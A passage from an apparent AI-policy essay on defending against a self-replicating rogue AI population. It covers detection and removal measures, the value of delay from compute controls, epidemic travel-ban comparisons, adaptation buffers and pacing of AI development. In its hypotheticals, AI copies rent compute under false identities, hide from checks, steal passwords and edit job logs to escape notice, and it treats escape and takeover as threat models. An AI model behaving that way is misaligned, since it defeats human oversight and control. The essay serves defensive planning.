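|---|---|---|---|
| Shared warnings between cloud providers | Noticing | Months if voluntary, years if compulsory | Other industries have similar exchanges; Somani and colleagues recommend better sharing for AI |
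| Decoys for AI agents | Noticing | Weeks for simple ones | Security teams already use ordinary decoys |
| A team for rapid analysis of AI | Attribution | Months with borrowed staff, longer otherwise | Participants in the US exercise wanted one |
| Network segmentation | Removal | Months for one company, many years for all | Available now, but unevenly used |
| Quarantine by internet providers | Removal | One to three years, mostly for legal work | Private networks do it; the household version is a proposal |
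| Hunter/killer AI | Removal | Unknown | A concept, according to Vermeer |
| Protected backups and practised rebuilds | Preventing restarts | Months for one organisation | Each organisation decides for itself |
| National emergency plan | All four | Months to write, longer to test | Exercises in the US and Europe |

Governments can act quickly after a shock. Within days of the Morris worm, the US defence research agency DARPA funded a center at Carnegie Mellon University to coordinate responses to computer emergencies. The worm was already spreading before the center began, but administrators could remove it without the center's help. A rogue AI population might be harder to remove by the time governments create a similar center, and several of the measures in the table would take longer to build than a fast-growing population would take to become dangerous.

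## What is delay worth if the response does not improve?

Suppose a compute control postpones the day when a rogue population becomes dangerous, and nobody prepares in the meantime. Whether people end up better off depends on how their odds change anyway. Let p(t) be the chance that the response succeeds if the confrontation comes at time t. A delay of Δ changes that chance by:

p(t + Δ) − p(t)

Suppose defences have a 40% chance of stopping a takeover attempt today. If they improve enough during the delay to raise that chance to 55%, the delay adds 15 percentage points. If the AI and the defences improve equally, the chance stays at 40% and the delay adds nothing by this measure, however long it lasts. If the AI improves faster and the chance falls to 30%, the delay loses 10 points.

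### What time is worth with the same defences

The formula includes only whether people win, but they would also care how soon a loss comes. In the earlier example, halving the population's growth rate postponed the danger by 399 days. If the chance of success stays at 40%, people still lose 60% of the time, but 13 months later. On average, that gives everyone alive about eight more months of ordinary life. Someone who cares mostly about people living now might value this a great deal, while someone who cares mostly about whether humanity has a long future would value it much less, because the chance of that future is the same.

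A slower population also runs for longer before it becomes dangerous, so people have more chances to notice it. Count one copy running for one day as a copy-day. If a population grows exponentially from N₀ copies to a danger threshold of N* at a net rate of g per day, the total number of copy-days before the threshold is:

(N* − N₀)/g

This is because the population adds gN copies on a day when N copies are running, so each day's copy-days equal that day's growth divided by g. Growth over the whole period is N* − N₀, so the total is (N* − N₀)/g copy-days. With 10 copies at the start, a threshold of 100,000 and a 30-day doubling time, the total is about 4.3 million. Halving g doubles it to about 8.7 million.

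Suppose each copy-day brings a one-in-ten-million chance that someone notices the copy and recognises what it is. The chance of this happening before the threshold is 35% for the faster population and 58% for the slower one. Defenders would almost certainly find both populations if detection were ten times as likely as this, and would almost certainly miss both if it were a hundred times less likely than this. The slower population's extra copy-days therefore matter most when finding a rogue AI is hard but not close to impossible.

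Many of these discoveries would come too late, because half of all copy-days fall within the last doubling. If defenders always need 90 days to act on a discovery, they would have to find the faster population before it reaches 12,500 copies, which they would manage only 5% of the time. The limit for the slower population is about 35,000 copies, and they would find it before then in 26% of cases. Slower growth can therefore help defenders a lot even if they never respond any faster.

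### Why detection has to lead to removal

An administrator who deletes a strange program from one server and tells nobody has removed one copy of the AI. The discovery is much more useful if it leads to a search for other copies. Without that search, the extra copy-days may even help the AI, because the slower population has twice as many copy-days to steal passwords, earn money or plan an attack.

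Suppose the AI also improves during the delay, so that people's chance of winning the final confrontation falls from 40% to 30%. If every discovery made at least 90 days ahead leads defenders to eradicate the AI population, people succeed 43% of the time without the control and 48% with it. If only half of those discoveries lead to eradication, people succeed 42% of the time without the control and 39% with it. The control makes no difference to the chance of success when about two-thirds of those discoveries lead to eradication. Governments have no agreed trigger for an emergency response, so even half may be optimistic.

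### How waiting can make things worse

Delay loses value most obviously if the AI improves, for example because copies switch to a newer open-weight model. But defenders get better models too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the balance between offensive and defensive AI as uncertain, and current efforts to make society more resilient as uneven and largely untested. Nobody can be confident whether p rises or falls if governments take no special action.

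A population of AI copies can also become harder to remove without growing, and a growth model would not show this change. If 500 copies all run at one cloud provider, that provider could stop them in an afternoon. Once those copies have spent a year moving to machines with several hundred owners in 30 countries, defenders need the cooperation of courts, police forces and companies that may never have dealt with one another.

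Controls may also select for the copies that are best at hiding. Suppose 90 careless and 10 careful groups of copies try to rent compute, and identity checks stop 95% of the careless groups but only 20% of the careful ones. Of the 12 or 13 groups that get through, eight are careful. The checks still help, because fewer careful groups get through than would have without them, but they also stop most of the careless groups, which might have revealed the problem. None of the 2026 experiments tested this, so the size of the effect is a guess.

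Slow growth might also reassure officials who ought to be worried. Suppose they have found 20 copies and continue to detect the same share of the total. If the population doubles every 30 days, their count would rise to 160 in 90 days, and they would probably treat that as an emergency. If it doubles every 60 days, the count would rise to 57, which looks more like a nuisance, even though both populations are growing exponentially.

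Small incidents may help prompt governments to prepare. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (2026), AI policy writer Anton Leicht predicts that policymakers will eventually try to slow AI, perhaps because misuse and loss-of-control incidents keep happening. A control that prevents many small incidents could therefore weaken the pressure to prepare for a large one. That is a poor reason to give up the control, but officials could decide in advance what number of copies, or what doubling time, will make them act, so that the decision doesn't depend on how alarmed they feel.

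### Is the window for restraint closing?

Barnett's *The Closing Window*, published in August 2026, gives a broader reason to expect p to fall. He lists 15 ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI development and rates how easily each could be reversed. He considers five almost impossible to reverse, including further progress in algorithms and the release of a catastrophically dangerous model. He rates six as difficult, such as losing track of existing chips, and four as reversible, such as governments refusing international inspection.

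Although Barnett mainly discusses training, several of his reasons also apply to removing copies that are already running. Smuggled chips leave no formal records, and governments that expect a ban might stockpile chips beforehand or hold them at military sites closed to inspectors. A rogue AI could later end up running on those chips. As businesses come to depend on AI, shutting down data centers in an emergency would also cost more, and AI companies would have more money to lobby against it.

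The timing is very uncertain. Barnett cites estimates that better algorithms cut the compute needed to reach a given capability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At the slow end, a model that needs 100,000 processors to train today would need only 100 in about six years. At the fast end, the same drop would take 20 months. Governments that planned for the slow estimate could run out of time while still debating a law.

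Barnett lists only ways governments' position could weaken, so his list can't show that it must get worse overall. Some of his recommendations would strengthen it. Governments could require new chips to prove their location before running, which would be feasible while a few factories make nearly all of them. As old chips wore out, this requirement would cover a growing share of the world's compute, so delay would help the defenders. Political support for controls could also grow. Barnett notes that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites despite deep distrust, and thinks leaders might accept similar checks on AI if they feared a catastrophe.

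His argument is strongest on software, because nobody can undo the discovery of a better algorithm. It is weaker on hardware and politics, which could change in either direction. He also makes a good case against waiting for a clear signal. Nobody knows how many untracked chips are too many, so governments may pass a point of no return without noticing. Location checks take years to spread through the world's chips, so a government that spends the first two years of a delay waiting for better evidence loses much of the benefit.

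### What travel bans achieved in epidemics

Health authorities have long used travel restrictions to buy time, and epidemiologists who measured or simulated the delay have mostly found discouraging results. In *Delaying the International Spread of Pandemic Influenza* (2006), Cooper, Pitman and colleagues simulated an influenza pandemic in 105 cities connected by real flight schedules. Restrictions achieved little unless authorities stopped more than 99% of travel from affected cities. Even stopping 99.9% left most cities with only a small chance of escaping the pandemic. Delays of six months or more were common only if authorities acted after only the first few cases. In the most plausible scenarios, the delay was short compared with the time needed to build up vaccine stocks.

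Exponential growth explains much of this. If authorities cut travel by 90%, the number of infected travellers returns to its old level once the epidemic has grown tenfold, which takes 3.3 doublings. *The effect of travel restrictions* (Chinazzi, Davis and colleagues, 2020) estimated a doubling time of 4.2 days for the early spread of COVID-19, so a 90% cut would delay the spread by about 14 days. The paper's much more detailed simulation also gave a delay of no more than two weeks for a 90% cut in travel to and from mainland China.

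The ban on travel from Wuhan in January 2020 came after the virus had reached other Chinese cities. Chinazzi and colleagues found that it delayed the epidemic in the rest of mainland China by only three to five days. The ban at first cut the number of cases carried abroad by 77%, but that number began to climb again within two to three weeks as travellers from other Chinese cities spread the virus.

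Simulations of the 2009 influenza pandemic gave similar results. *Human Mobility Networks, Travel Restrictions, and the Global Spread of 2009 H1N1* reports a delay of under 20 days for every country, even when the simulated restrictions began earlier than the real ones. In a model of Hong Kong summarised in *Lessons from past pandemics*, cutting air travel by 99% delayed the epidemic's peak by up to two weeks, and restricting land travel as well raised the delay to about three and a half weeks. The epidemic still reached at least 90% of its size without restrictions.

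Near-total restrictions may be an exception. The review *Nonpharmaceutical Measures for Pandemic Influenza in Nonhealthcare Settings* cites a simulation in which cutting travel by 80%, 90% and 99% delayed the export of an infected case by an average of 5.3, 11.7 and 131.7 days respectively. The last jump may occur because an epidemic can burn out at home before one of the few remaining travellers carries it abroad. People who recover are often immune for a while, so an epidemic runs short of people to infect. A rogue AI population wouldn't burn out like this unless owners fixed their machines faster than it spread to new ones.

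These studies cover the length of the delay in much more detail than how governments used it. Two weeks might let a hospital train staff and order supplies, but the first COVID-19 vaccines arrived more than ten months after the Wuhan ban. Delay was more valuable in Australia because it lasted long enough to vaccinate most adults before the virus spread widely there. Australia's travel bans reduced imported cases by about 88% in the first half of 2020, according to *Should international borders re-open?*, but the country also used lockdowns and compulsory quarantine, so the travel bans were only part of the reason for the delay.

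Travel restrictions also work better when combined with other measures. Mateus, Otete and colleagues (2014) reviewed 23 studies in *Effectiveness of travel restrictions in the rapid containment of human influenza* and found that restrictions delayed influenza's spread, but they did not think the evidence supported relying on restrictions alone. In Chinazzi and colleagues' simulation, combining travel restrictions with a 25% reduction in transmission moved the Chinese epidemic's peak from around the end of April to late June.

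Identity checks in a single country resemble a travel ban, because copies keep multiplying elsewhere and trying to get in. If the checks let through one attempt in ten, they protect that country's cloud for about 3.3 doublings, which is 17 days if the population doubles every five days and 100 days if it doubles every 30. Lowering the acquisition rate everywhere, or removing running copies, is more like reducing transmission. The epidemic studies suggest that these measures deserve more effort than strict checks at one group of providers.

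### Adaptation buffers

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, made a related argument in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). She proposes that governments treat the gap between the best models and widely available ones as an "adaptation buffer". The buffer begins when people can clearly foresee a dangerous capability and ends when almost anyone can get it. In the meantime, governments and companies can strengthen their defences, partly by using the best models before attackers have them.

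Toner thinks it is a mistake to try to keep a fixed level of capability out of the wrong hands forever, because the cost of reaching it falls so quickly. A task that takes a world-class cluster today may run on a gaming chip in a couple of years. She imagines a world in which the amount of uranium needed for a bomb keeps shrinking, until inspectors have to watch anyone who owns a large enough plot of land. Controls would become more intrusive and less effective each year.

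The buffer grows if governments delay the spread of a capability or researchers forecast it sooner. A warning that comes six months earlier provides as much preparation time as a control that delays the capability by six months, and it still provides that time if a rogue AI evades access controls by opening an account under a false name.

Secrecy can reduce the time governments have to prepare. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) argues that the value of society's defences depends on the time between companies telling governments about a dangerous capability and irresponsible people obtaining it. When the paper appeared, government AI institutes tested models only before public release and could not track those that companies used internally. If a company uses a dangerous model internally for four months before telling anyone, the government has four fewer months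 to prepare.

Other researchers also make adaptation central. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines adaptation as reducing the expected harm from a given capability at a given level of spread. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) adds that the same model may be acceptable to release in a resilient society and unacceptable in a fragile one. Released weights can also help defenders, but a release lowers overall risk only if defences improve and spread faster than the models do, and faster than attackers get access to the models.

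The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan expect less from delay and put more emphasis on resilience. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they argue that restricting access gains a few months at most. They also call it brittle because it depends on one chokepoint, which a single breakthrough that made training cheap could remove. The damage would be worse if governments had relied on the restriction and neglected everything else. They were replying to the journalist Derek Thompson, not to Toner. Toner accepts short delays for much the same reasons. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that resilience needs funding, new laws and cooperation between many agencies, and that the US government is not good at this. That makes a constant or falling p quite plausible.

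One reader of Toner's post feared that attack might stay ahead of defence however long the buffer lasted. Another was reassured that hardly anyone exploits the huge vulnerabilities that already exist, because this suggests that few people want to cause mass harm. That reassurance would not apply to a rogue AI population, because every copy could be an attacker.

Toner warns that the buffer might be too short, and says that her argument doesn't cover AI takeover. People have plenty of experience with the misuse of dangerous tools, but none with machines more capable than they are. This limit is sensible, but her argument could still apply to weak rogue AIs, which would mostly break in through the same flaws that criminals use. A hospital that prepares for criminals would also be preparing for those AIs. Against an AI that plans better than its opponents, Toner's argument gives no reason to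 expect p to rise.

### Slowing AI development as well

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build tools for slowing automated AI development. The signatories included Anthropic's Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They wrote that society may need "the option to buy time", and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, stresses that they want mechanisms ready for later and did not ask for a slowdown now. OpenAI responded that AI progress may at some point become so fast that the world needs to pace it, according to CNA's *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*.

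Pacing would limit how capable the newest models are, wherever they run. Compute access controls limit how many copies of any model can run without authorization. A government could adopt either policy without the other. Under pacing, developers could still lose control of a model they already have, and compute access controls don't stop a small population of unauthorized copies from switching to a better model.

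Slower development would, however, leave rogue AIs with worse models to steal or download. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) makes this point about Chinese companies, which would have less capable American models to steal or use to train their own. The earlier example, in which the danger threshold halves every 180 days, gives a rough idea of the benefit. A population that doubles every 30 days becomes dangerous after 342 days. If pacing made the threshold halve every 360 days instead, that population would become dangerous after 368 days, a gain of only 26. For a population that doubles every 60 days, the same pacing would gain 85 days. Pacing is therefore worth more when other controls have already slowed the population's growth.

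*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), by Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean of the AI Futures Project, proposes a cap on the share of compute that AI companies use to make AI more capable. Companies would disclose how they use their compute, and independent auditors would check the figures. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. They think a year is most likely not enough to prevent a takeover, so governments should use it to agree on something more durable. Without an agreement, the takeover would probably only be delayed by a year.

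Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, aren't sure that the benefits of pacing outweigh its downsides. They still want governments to prepare for it, using measures that would have few downsides even if the danger were small. These include technology that helps society withstand and recover from AI-driven disruption, which would be useful against a rogue population whether or not anyone slowed the companies.

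Pacing could also make defence harder if it delayed the models that defenders use. Larsen and Dean's plan would reduce this problem by moving compute into other work. In their example, the share of compute used to make AI more capable falls from 64% to 19%, while the share used for software that monitors for misuse rises from 4% to 11%. The share for serving customers rises from 19% to 51%. This extra supply could make AI cheaper to use, including for a rogue AI posing as a customer.

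The disclosures might help detect an AI that misuses its own developer's processors, which customer checks miss. To produce the figures, a company would have to log every job on its machines, including who started it and how many processor-hours it used. Staff or auditors could then look for unauthorised jobs, as long as the AI couldn't edit the log.
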